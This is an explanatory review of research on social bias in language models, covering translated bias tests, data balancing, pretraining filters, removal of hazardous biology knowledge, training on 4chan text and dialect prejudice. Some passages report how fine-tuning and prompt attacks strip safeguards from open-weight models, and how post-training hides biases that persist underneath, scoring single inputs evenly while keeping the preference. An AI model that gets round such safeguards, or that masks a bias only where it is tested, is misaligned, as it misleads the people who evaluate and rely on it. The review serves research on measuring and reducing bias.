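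A bias test can be extended to more languages by translating it. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) translated 362 English items into seven languages. Each item pairs a stereotyped version of a sentence with a counter-stereotyped one, and the study measured which version ten open models assigned a higher probability. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and a higher score means a preference for the stereotype. The average was 0.536 in English, and every model scored lower in all seven other languages, with averages falling to 0.506 in Hindi and 0.505 in Swahili. These lower scores may not mean that the models are less biased in those languages.

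Kumar first checked how much scores vary within a single language. Rewording the English items typically moved a model's average by 0.008. The drop for Spanish was 0.007, so it may be just noise. The drops for Hindi, Korean and Swahili were clearly larger than rewording could explain.

But a real drop in the average doesn't necessarily mean less bias. Suppose a model scores 0.65 on each of two English items, averaging 0.65. If it scores 0.65 and 0.35 on the Hindi versions, its average falls to 0.50, although its preferences are just as strong as in English.

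The results look more like this than like a loss of preference. Scores differed from 0.5 by an average of 0.12 in English and by 0.11 to 0.16 in most of the other languages. Hindi's figure was lower, but only because its longer sentences diluted the measure. Items' original scores correlated at 0.48 with their scores after rewording in English, but at only 0.23 with their scores after translation. The study could not establish whether the models had learned different stereotypes in each language or translation had changed what the items express.

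Small mistakes in the software can also hide the result. One of the tests Kumar used marks the anti-stereotyped answer with a 0, which is easy to misread as marking the stereotyped one. When Kumar deliberately put this mistake and a similar labelling mistake back into the analysis, English appeared slightly anti-stereotyped and none of the differences between languages was reliable.

Scores can change even when the language and the test sentence stay the same. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had five open models choose "he" or "she" for a person whose sex the sentence didn't reveal, such as a mechanic phoning a customer about a repair. In four of the models, the choices correlated with how feminine people rate each role.

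The team then added a sentence in front that used a pronoun for the customer. It gave no information about the mechanic's sex, but the correlation with stereotypes disappeared in most cases. In most of the models, the customer's pronoun became the best predictor of the mechanic's, usually because the model repeated it. But repetition doesn't explain all the results. For 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model, the team could not describe the result as a fixed preference that the extra sentence had shifted.

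The models were still unfair, because they chose a sex without any grounds. But a developer who tested them only on isolated sentences would measure a stereotype that may not appear in a conversation, and would miss the tendency to copy an irrelevant pronoun. If the developer then removed stereotyped sentences about mechanics from the training data, the score might improve without much change for users.

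### What outsiders can see

The data audits described here all used corpora that anyone can download, but few developers publish their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found training data among the most opaque subjects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes to the questions and the list of companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies had also stopped disclosing things they used to disclose.

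Models that anyone can download may come with little information about their data. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 of them against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, and the models met an average of 8.9. Disclosure was adequate for 37 models on the amount of data, but for only three on the mix of content and two on the mix of languages. Meta named the data sources for its first Llama model and gave the share of each, but did not do so for its successors. The 14 most open projects described or released enough for outsiders to reproduce the data, so researchers can at least count the languages themselves.

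The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 doesn't give the proportions of different content in the training data, so nobody outside the company can calculate the data's representation bias.

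For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act also requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The target distribution is therefore the people the system will be used on, but the Act doesn't say how closely the data has to match it. Technical standards are supposed to supply such details, but they weren't ready in time.

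That was one reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Until those dates, developers have no binding duty under the Act to make this data representative.

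The amendments may make some skews easier to find before then. As Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, they extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, and counting groups of people usually requires such data.

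## Does changing the mix of data change a model's bias?

Retraining a model on different data shows the effect of the data only if everything else stays the same, including the model's size and the length of training. Researchers also need to know how much of any difference is due to chance. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so two models trained on identical data with different seeds can end up with somewhat different biases.

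### Balancing a billion captioned pictures

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained most of their models on a billion captioned pictures from the web. They compared the original data with two balanced versions. For the first, they dropped about a tenth of the examples so that men and women appeared equally often in the rest and no occupation was more common with one gender than the other. For the second, they also made a few dozen objects, such as briefcases, tools and computers, equally common with both genders. A language model had suggested these objects as possible links between gender and occupation.

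To measure representation bias, the team showed the models 8,000 pictures from ImageNet, few of which contain people, and had them choose between "man" and "woman". A picture of a teapot gives no reason to choose either, so an unbiased model should give both labels the same probability on average. To measure association bias, the team used pictures of people and compared how strongly the models linked each occupation with men and with women.

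Balancing the data reduced both representation bias and association bias. When the models were trained on more of the original data instead, representation bias stayed about the same and association bias grew, probably because the models had more time to learn the associations in the data.

The team also switched between original and balanced data after 10% or 90% of training. Representation bias depended mostly on whichever version came last, even if that was only the final 10%. Association bias changed gradually with the share of training spent on balanced data, and the order made little difference.

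The experiment did not establish why the two behave differently. One possible reason is that the first test measures a general leaning towards one label, which a small adjustment can shift for every picture at once. Association bias consists of many separate links, such as the one between nurses and women, and a model may need to see many pictures of nurses before that link weakens.

A developer could therefore correct a general leaning with a short final stage of training on balanced data, but going back to skewed data would undo the correction. Correcting associations takes much longer training on balanced data, and the team recommends using it from the start.

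Even then, most of the association bias can remain. The team trained two models of a newer design on ten billion examples each, one with balancing and one without. It showed each model a man and a woman and asked which one had a given occupation. The table gives the largest difference for any occupation, in percentage points, between the probabilities of choosing the man and the woman.

| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
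|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Balancing the training data closed between an eighth and just over a quarter of the gap. Software had labelled the gender and occupation of the people in the data, so some of the remaining bias may come from mislabelled examples.

The balanced model was also slightly more accurate on every standard test the team ran. Balancing had made the earlier models better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions. The team traced the worse matching to the loss of pictures of people, and reproduced it by dropping such pictures at random. Better-filtered data and the newer design seem to have prevented the problem.

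### Why related objects helped with one bias and not the other

Balancing the objects as well as the occupations reduced representation bias further, but it made the reduction in association bias smaller.

The first result follows from how the team measured representation bias. Most of the test pictures show objects. If cars and tools appear mainly with men in the training data, a picture of an empty car makes the model more likely to choose "man". Balancing the objects weakens that link, but making occupations equally common does not.

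In theory, balancing the objects should have reduced bias about occupations too. A cockpit is full of machinery, so a model that links machinery with men may link pilots with men even if half the pilots in its data are women. Unlabelled children may have had a similar effect in the kitchen pictures that Wang and colleagues balanced.

The team thinks the extra conditions probably competed with the original ones. Suppose a curator can drop only 100 of 1,000 pictures. Breaking the link between gender and occupation requires dropping 100, and breaking the link between gender and objects requires dropping a different 100. If the curator drops 50 from each group, about half of each link remains. The team's software compromises in this way when it cannot meet every condition, so each added object can leave more of the occupational bias in place.

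Balancing data for an incomplete list of objects can also make bias worse. Suppose pictures of pilots contain machinery, which appears more often with men in the data, and uniforms, which appear more often with women. The two cues partly cancel out. If the curator balances only the uniforms, nothing offsets the machinery, and the model links pilots with men more strongly than before. The newer models in the table were trained on data balanced for objects as well as occupations, so balancing for occupations alone might have closed more of the gap.

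### How early language models learn stereotypes

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of language models saved during training. They used two English benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, made up of paired sentences like those in the test that Kumar translated. One sentence might describe Italy as full of lazy people and the other as full of diligent people. The score here is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype, so a neutral model would score 50%.

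In the billion-parameter version of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the scores rose most during roughly the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also acquiring its general language ability. The team suggests that the model learned both from which words tend to occur together.

To check this, the team sampled the training text and counted how often each group's name appeared near the stereotyped word and near the alternative. The models tended to favor the stereotype more strongly when the name appeared more often near the stereotyped word than near the alternative. This correlation was absent before training and appeared within the first 2,000 steps.

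The overall scores then stayed fairly level through midtraining and post-training. From the base models to the assistants built from them, the preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14% in Olmo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, but fell by 9% in Llama 3.2.

The team also added noise to a model's internal representation of the group's name, which disrupted the preference for the stereotype. It then restored the original signal at one point in the network at a time. A signal copied from the assistant restored the base model's preference about as well as the base model's own signal did, and the reverse was also true. Post-training apparently changed this part of the models little.

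Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to tackle bias during pretraining. But they studied ordinary later training, not a stage designed to weaken stereotypes, so the level scores do not show that such a stage would fail. In the picture experiment, association bias fell when balanced data came late, although how much it fell depended on how long the model trained on that data.

The early checkpoints also show that the distance of a CrowS-Pairs score from 50% is not a reliable measure of how much bias a model has learned. Before any training, the billion-parameter Pythia model rated the stereotyped sentence as more likely in 57.8% of the pairs about gender. A network with random weights has learned no stereotypes, so this result must come from something else about the sentences, perhaps the lengths of their words. By the end of training, the gender score had barely changed, to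 58.4%, while the disability score had risen from 44.6% to 78.5%.

### Twenty-five ordinary recipes

The same team then compared 25 models that other researchers had trained on different pretraining recipes. Each model had one billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Some recipes used different web corpora or mixed two of them. Others left out a source, such as Reddit or computer code, or applied a stricter quality filter. To see how much scores vary by chance, the team tested ten smaller Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds.

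| | CrowS-Pairs, range | Standard deviation (points) | StereoSet, range | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seeds, same data | 48.8–52.8% | 1.2 | 56.6–59.5% | 0.8 |
| 25 recipes | 52.0–59.8% | 1.8 | 59.4–63.7% | 1.1 |

Results varied more between recipes than between seeds, but not by much. If chance affects billion-parameter models as much as the smaller ones, it accounts for about half of the variance between recipes. The team tested only one seed for each recipe, so it could not measure the effect of chance directly.

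Scores for single categories are even less certain. For stereotypes about physical appearance, results ranged from 45.8% to 65.3% across the ten seeds, a spread of more than 19 points, even though the training text was the same. The spread across the 25 recipes was only 15 points. CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs in this category, so the spread across seeds amounts to 14 pairs.

It is hard to say what removing a source does when benchmarks disagree. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. A developer who ran only one benchmark could conclude that Reddit makes a model more racially biased or less, depending on which one they ran. The overall scores barely changed, from 56.2% to 56.3% on CrowS-Pairs and from 61.0% to 60.4% on StereoSet.

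A filter's effect also depended on the text it filtered. When the researchers kept the 10% of documents that a quality classifier rated highest, the CrowS-Pairs score rose by 3.7 points for one corpus and fell by 1.9 for another.

One kind of filter, which uses a classifier to rate how educational a page is, did make a noticeable difference. Keeping the top 10% of one corpus lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.2% to 55.4%, and keeping the top 3% lowered it to 52.0%. That seven-point drop is much larger than the differences between random seeds. But the StereoSet score fell by only two points, from 61.9% to 60.0%. The filter may have removed stereotypes that CrowS-Pairs happens to cover, or it may have left the model less familiar with its informal language.

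The small effect of most recipes is not surprising, because different parts of the web contain many of the same associations. Suppose sentences about nurses use "she" 80% of the time on Reddit and 75% of the time elsewhere, and Reddit supplies a tenth of these sentences. Removing Reddit would lower the overall figure only from 75.5% to 75%. Adding a copy of every sentence with the pronoun swapped would lower it to 50%.

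### Swapping the words in a small corpus

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) changed which words appear together in a training corpus, which the 25 recipes were not designed to do. The corpus had 100 million words, about as many as a child has encountered by age 13. Training the small model took about 30 hours of graphics processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, the older language model it resembles.

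Words for men were twice as common as words for women in the original corpus. For every sentence with a gendered word, the team added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus 59% larger. Bias normally grew as the model trained, but it stayed clearly lower when the model trained on the enlarged corpus. Four different seeds gave similar results.

To check whether the extra text had an effect of its own, the team also trained a model on a corpus that repeated the same number of randomly chosen sentences. That model's language ability suffered about as much, but its bias fell only slightly, so most of the reduction came from reversing the gender.

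In another experiment, a language model rewrote the corpus, randomly changing references to gender and race. This reduced bias more than the reversed copies did and slightly improved the small model's language ability. The team suggests that the rewriting covered more characteristics and added more variety to the text.

These experiments show that changing the associations in training data can reduce measured bias where changing the sources does little. But the reversed sentences closely resemble the test, CrowS-Pairs, in which many pairs differ only in the group they mention, such as "old people" and "young people". A model trained on both versions of every gendered sentence will tend to give them similar probabilities, but it might still treat a woman's job application unfairly. The team considers its models too limited to test for this and says promising methods still need to be confirmed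 on larger models.

### Repetition, exceptions and explanations

A curator who wants to weaken a stereotype can remove sentences that repeat it or add ones that contradict it. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) compared several ways of writing about a stereotype. They invented a group called valins, who are poor, and a kind of object called pezzdens, which are fast, so that the model could not have learned about either elsewhere. They trained a 68-million-parameter model from scratch on simple children's stories, adding a story about one of these categories at every hundredth example. They also removed the words "poor" and "fast" from the ordinary stories.

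The added stories differed from one training run to the next:

- Repetition stories stated that valins are poor, without details or exceptions.
- Exception stories described a valin who was not poor and gave no reason.
- Explained stories gave circumstances that made valins poor or kept them from being poor.
- A mixture combined all of these with stories about several named valins, each of them poor.

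The team then compared the probability of the word "poor" after different phrases. A model that has learned the link should assign "poor" a higher probability for valins with no money than for valins in general, and a lower probability for valins with a lot of money. An irrelevant detail, as in "short valins", should make little difference. The team ran equivalent tests for pezzdens and averaged the results.

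With repetition, the model gave the plain statement at least as high a probability as the one with an irrelevant detail in 90% of comparisons. But a relevant detail, such as having no money, raised the probability in only 3%. The model seems to have memorised the statement without learning when it applies.

Unexplained exceptions had nearly the opposite effect. The plain statement was at least as likely as the one with an irrelevant detail in only 17% of comparisons, which the team takes as a sign that the exceptions had largely erased the general rule. But this also means the model usually gave "poor" a higher probability for short valins than for valins in general, which makes no sense because being short was irrelevant.

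Explained stories did the most to teach the model to use relevant details, which raised the probability in 62% of comparisons. They also weakened the general rule, with the plain statement at least as likely in 35%. The stories explained both poverty and exceptions, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of explaining exceptions.

The mixture worked best overall, but the model met the team's expectations in only 51% of comparisons, against 47% with repetition and about 41% with exceptions. No version taught the model to reliably tell a detail that makes poverty less likely from a direct contradiction, such as "rich valins".

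When asked to continue a story about a valin, the model trained on repetition wrote about a poor one. A model trained on all the types, in order of difficulty, wrote about a valin called Nira who was not poor and had many toys and a shiny car. Both models still completed "The valins are" with "poor".

This suggests that varied examples with explanations are more useful to a curator than many bare counterexamples. The evidence is limited, though, because the team tested only two invented links. They also compared probabilities with one another, which does not show how strong the stereotype was in each model.

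### Whether fine-tuning can override pretraining

Developers would save a lot of money if they could correct biases by fine-tuning, which means training a base model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated this for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment like those people make. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked a model how much of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. A model with this bias gives a higher figure when it has seen the 74% first.

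Researchers fine-tuned two base models, Olmo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two sets of example answers, using three seeds for each combination. If the example answers determined the biases, models fine-tuned on the same set should have had similar biases.

Models with the same base were more alike than models with the same example answers. The team measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when group members resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, grouping them by example answers gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. All three scores are low, so even models with the same base differed considerably. In a more detailed comparison of 200 scenarios for most of the biases, the scores were 0.066 for the base and 0.034 for the answers, both significantly higher than chance.

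Fine-tuning still had large effects on individual biases. One test checked whether a model judged arguments by believability instead of logic. Both base models scored close to zero, but after each was fine-tuned on its usual examples, Olmo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. With the examples swapped, most Olmo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive. Fine-tuning brought out the bias, but its direction depended mainly on the base model.

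This does not prove that the pretraining data was responsible, because Olmo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the data. A better test would pretrain the same model on two different corpora and fine-tune both versions on the same examples, but the team considered this too expensive. The team did find the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

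The result is consistent with the picture experiment, in which associations changed more the longer the model trained on new data. Because fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining, many of the base model's associations should survive it. But cognitive biases mostly concern judgment rather than social groups, and may not respond to training in the same way.

### Limits of scale and of the benchmarks

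The largest language model that any of these teams tested had 32 billion parameters, but the experiments that varied only the pretraining text used models with about a billion or fewer. Results can change with model size. Mun and colleagues also tested existing models on 199 links between a category and a trait. In Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, how closely the training text associated the category with the trait was unrelated to how flexibly the model used the link. In those with a billion or more, the correlation was positive but weak, and statistically significant only for the largest model.

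Larger models also did worse on one test. A relevant detail made the trait more likely in 82% of comparisons for the smallest Pythia model, but in only about half for the largest models. The team suspects that larger models memorise the general statement more strongly. If so, a mix of examples that teaches a small model to use a stereotype less rigidly may not be enough for a large one.

Some evidence suggests that small models can stand in for others when testing bias-reduction methods. Trhlik and colleagues applied several such methods to both BERT and their own model, and the resulting changes in bias and language ability in the two models had a correlation of 0.98. However, BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, so this result is weak evidence about the models behind today's assistants.

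The benchmarks are another limitation. Most evidence about social bias in language models comes from the probabilities that models assign to English sentences. Yahia and colleagues also tried a test in which models answer questions, but many early checkpoints gave no valid answer, and others favoured one answer letter regardless of the question. According to Trhlik and colleagues, earlier research found only a limited correlation between sentence tests and bias in practical tasks.

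None of the five teams made targeted changes to the pretraining data of a large language model and then tested its behaviour as an assistant. That would require at least two complete training runs, each of which can take weeks, and preferably several seeds for each version of the data.

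## Should harmful text be removed or kept?

Developers already filter pretraining data on a huge scale to remove text they consider harmful. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most leading AI companies do at least some basic filtering for safety. The reasoning is that a model cannot easily reproduce text it was never trained on. If developers only add safeguards afterwards, the unwanted material stays in the model, and someone may find a way to extract it.

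Critics reply that filters also discard harmless text, much of it by or about minorities, and that a model may need to be trained on some abusive text to recognise abuse. Both arguments have experimental support, but the experiments concern different kinds of text.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Removal has worked best for facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build open-weight models that lack knowledge useful for making biological weapons. Anyone can download and modify such models. As a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge, the researchers used exam questions about related biology that experts considered safe to publish.

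Their filter worked in two stages. A program first searched every document for terms associated with the subject. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking and were kept. A small classifier then determined which of the others to drop. Running it took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every document the search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

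The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did much worse on the biology questions, with no measurable loss elsewhere. They also resisted attacks that fine-tuned them on the missing subject for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, whereas an attacker can usually undo the safeguards of an open-weight model within a few hundred steps. The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool, and no defence the team tried withstood fine-tuning and retrieval together.

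Rathi and Radford removed text about medicine, a harmless subject, because models small enough for their budget contain too little knowledge of dangerous subjects for the removal to make a measurable difference. They compared two methods. One drops every document that a classifier labels as medical. The other hides only the medical words and phrases, so an article about growing lettuce in water keeps everything except its remark about food poisoning.

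Hiding phrases worked far better than removing whole documents. With phrases hidden, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one of their answers described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Their knowledge of other subjects hardly suffered, apart from a slight drop in biology. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although today's leading models are much larger than any in the experiment.

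Document filters probably do worse because models can learn from short pieces of text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, learned basic French from short quotations in English web pages.

### Why attitudes are harder to remove than facts

A model can learn the dose of a drug only from sentences that give the dose or let the model work it out, and a curator can look for those sentences. But a model learns a stereotype mostly from how often a group and a trait appear together, and the sentences that teach it may all be unobjectionable.

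Suppose 1,000 sentences in a corpus mention some group. Twenty are insults, and 300 others come from ordinary news reports that mention the group in connection with crime. A perfect toxicity filter removes the 20 insults, which slightly raises the share of sentences that link the group with crime, from 30% to 30.6% (300/980). A model trained on the filtered text may use fewer slurs, but the text provides just as much basis for associating the group with crime.

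A model can also learn to refuse questions about material removed from its training data, but how well it does so depends on how the material was removed. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model that had never seen the medical phrases refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

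Rathi and Radford think the successful model had an easy task because it only needed to tell words in its training data from words that weren't. Abuse consists largely of ordinary words, which also appear in the harmless sentences a model trains on, so a model trained without abuse has little basis for recognizing it. Rathi and Radford tested their explanation by checking whether the filtered models could tell neurology from infectious disease, two subjects missing from their training data. The models had difficulty, as the explanation predicts. A developer who removed two subjects would therefore find it hard to set different rules for each.

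### What filters remove by mistake

Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that filtering toxic text out of training data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) recount in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. In 2021, Albert Xu and colleagues found that removing text with identity words can make a model work less well for the people those words describe.

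Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined whom such filters affect. They tested four:

- the list of mostly sexual words that Google had used to clean C4
- a list of racist and misogynist slurs
- a general toxicity classifier
- a classifier trained on posts from Reddit communities that the site had banned for abuse.

They also tested three guardrails, models that check prompts and answers while people use an assistant. They ran all seven on English sentences from Common Crawl.

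C4's word list flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender (non-transgender) people. It flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men. All three guardrails showed the same pattern. The slur list flagged a slightly smaller share of transgender mentions (3.5%) than cisgender ones (5.7%), because it contains no slurs aimed specifically at transgender people.

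These percentages don't mean that the word list would remove three-quarters of everything written about transgender people. Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, and this can distort a comparison between groups. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention group A and 1,000 mention group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by any filter | 100 | 200 |
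| Flagged by the word list | 77 | 97 |
| Word list's share of flagged sentences | 77% | 48.5% |
| Word list's share of all sentences | 7.7% | 9.7% |

Here the word list removes more sentences about group B, although it accounts for a much larger share of the flagged sentences about group A. The published figures show that when a filter flags a sentence about a transgender person, the sentence usually contains a word on the sexual list. Measuring how much more often filters remove such sentences would require the rates among all sentences. The earlier audit of C4 is better evidence that the list removes harmless pages about sexual minorities, because it compared the corpus with an unfiltered version.

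What gets removed also depends heavily on the filter. The word list flagged 99.3% of the mentions of Central Americans in the same set of sentences, while the two classifiers flagged 8.1% and 0.4%. A rate so high may come from a single type of page, such as adult advertising. The filters also missed some harmful text. Among about 257,000 sentences that none of them had flagged, one guardrail labelled 2,948 as toxic or demeaning.

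Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The true rates for flagged web text are probably lower, because the team had picked many sentences on which the seven systems disagreed. The students gave the same verdict on 85% of the sentences, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, since both kept a large majority.

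The students' reasons are more informative than their totals. They wanted to keep 76 sentences for practical information, such as how a doctor examines a wart, and 54 because they expressed a political viewpoint. In advertisements for sex work, they marked 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as objects, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible. A more accurate classifier would not resolve this conflict, because someone has to decide which of the two harms is worse.

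### The case for keeping some toxic text

Li and colleagues argue that developers should judge pretraining data by the finished model rather than the base model. They trained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on C4 and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for its abusive language. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models at each step.

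The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose to 20%. They also got steadily better at detecting toxicity, and a moderate amount of 4chan text slightly improved their general knowledge scores.

The team's explanation depends on how a model stores concepts. Inside a model, each piece of text is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Concepts such as toxicity often correspond to directions in that space. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure how entangled concept *i* is by its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

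Eᵢ = maxⱼ | vᵢ · vⱼ |

where each v is a direction of length one. The result is 0 if a concept is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. When *N* concepts share *M* dimensions and there are more concepts than dimensions, they cannot all have low entanglement. The highest value among them must be at least

√[ (*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) × *M*) ]

For three concepts in a plane, this is √(1/4) = 0.5, which they reach when they lie along lines 60 degrees apart. Toxicity's entanglement can fall to zero if it lies at a right angle to both of the others, but those two then lie along the same line and the model can't separate them.

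Li and colleagues suggest that a model gives a concept a more separate direction when the training data contains more examples of it. They tested this with a tiny model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. One group of patterns was rare at first and badly entangled, but as they added more examples of it, its entanglement fell to about the level of the other patterns.

A model is easier to correct if it has a separate internal direction for toxicity. Steering, one correction method, pushes the model's internal signals away from that direction while it writes. If the direction overlaps with the one for discussing racism, for example, steering will also make the model worse at discussing racism. With more toxic training text, the overlap should be smaller and steering should do less damage.

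The table compares models trained on C4 alone with models whose data was 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from two prompt sets, ToxiGen (which concerns minority groups) and RealToxicityPrompts. The last columns give prediction error on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% | RealToxicity, clean | RealToxicity, 10% | Error, clean | Error, 10% |
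|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
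| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained on clean data before correction, but less toxic after every type of correction. When 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data, steering became less effective again.

The advantage is smaller than it appears in the bottom row, because strong steering damaged the 4chan model more. A fairer comparison is between models with similar prediction errors, such as the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). Of these two, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Training on preferences gives the clearest result, with much lower toxicity on both tests and nearly the same prediction error. Fine-tuning on example answers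 gained only two points.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The models with 4chan data were trained on more text in total, and the team did not add the same amount of harmless text to the clean model. The toxicity scores come from Perspective, an automatic tool whose ratings match those of human raters about 88% of the time, according to earlier research that Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) cite in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. A low score mainly means the absence of offensive language, so a model with a low score might still politely describe a group as lazy or dangerous.

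Steering is applied while the model is running, so anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out and get the model that scores 49.5 instead of 41.4. A company that keeps its model on its own servers doesn't have this problem. The 4chan data by itself made little difference to deliberate attacks on the prompt, which succeeded 82% of the time against the model trained on it and 80% against the clean model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 38.5% for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one.

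A developer could also keep the toxic text and label it. Li and colleagues tried a method from earlier research that starts each training document with a sentence stating whether it is toxic. They then prompted the trained model for non-toxic text. This reduced the ToxiGen score to 19.0 but left the RealToxicityPrompts score almost unchanged at 30.1.

### Whether later correction removes a bias or hides it

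Keeping toxic text makes sense only if the later correction is reliable. Li and colleagues themselves cite research which found that post-training bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic text but doesn't remove them. For stereotypes, the best evidence of a similar effect comes from studies of dialect.

In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested language models for dialect bias by adapting a method that sociolinguists developed in the 1960s, in which people rated recordings of one speaker saying the same thing in different accents. They gave the models tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, then compared the adjectives the models predicted for the writers. The models more often predicted words like "dirty" and "lazy" for writers of African American English. When the team asked about African Americans by name, the answers were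 more positive. Training on human feedback widened the gap between the two results, because it made the answers about African Americans more positive without changing the bias against their dialect.

The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, according to *Covert Racism in AI*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. One of the researchers, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, said in the article that companies were "playing whack-a-mole" and had improved only on the things people had criticised.

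Newer research confirms the prejudice but complicates this explanation. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three post-trained models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English versions worse on average. The gap grew when the models rated both versions side by side, as they would when ranking job applicants, although other versions of Llama did not show this increase consistently. The gap grew further when the prompt named the dialects.

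If post-training had trained the models to hide their prejudice whenever someone mentions the group, naming the dialect should have reduced the gap. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also reports the unexpected result that labels such as "speaker of a German dialect" increase the bias. One possible explanation is that developers have trained their models to be careful about race but given little thought to the names of dialects. That would fit Kalluri's remark, since the correction would cover only the words that critics had tested.

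Kondapally and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by fine-tuning the models to give both versions of a tweet the same scores, using each model's own score for the standard version as the right answer. This reduced the gap for some traits when the models scored one tweet at a time, but it did not consistently do so in side-by-side comparisons. The models seem to have learned to score single tweets more evenly without losing the underlying preference, which a developer who tested only single tweets would have missed.

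Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes how Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University studied whether such judgments reflect race or the low prestige of a dialect. Ten open-weight models judged the writers of 260 groups of sentences as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. Each group expressed one meaning in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. If a model rates writers lower for using Pidgin but not for using Nigerian Standard English, prestige is a more likely explanation than race. The study found that models can associate the dialects with different stereotypes.

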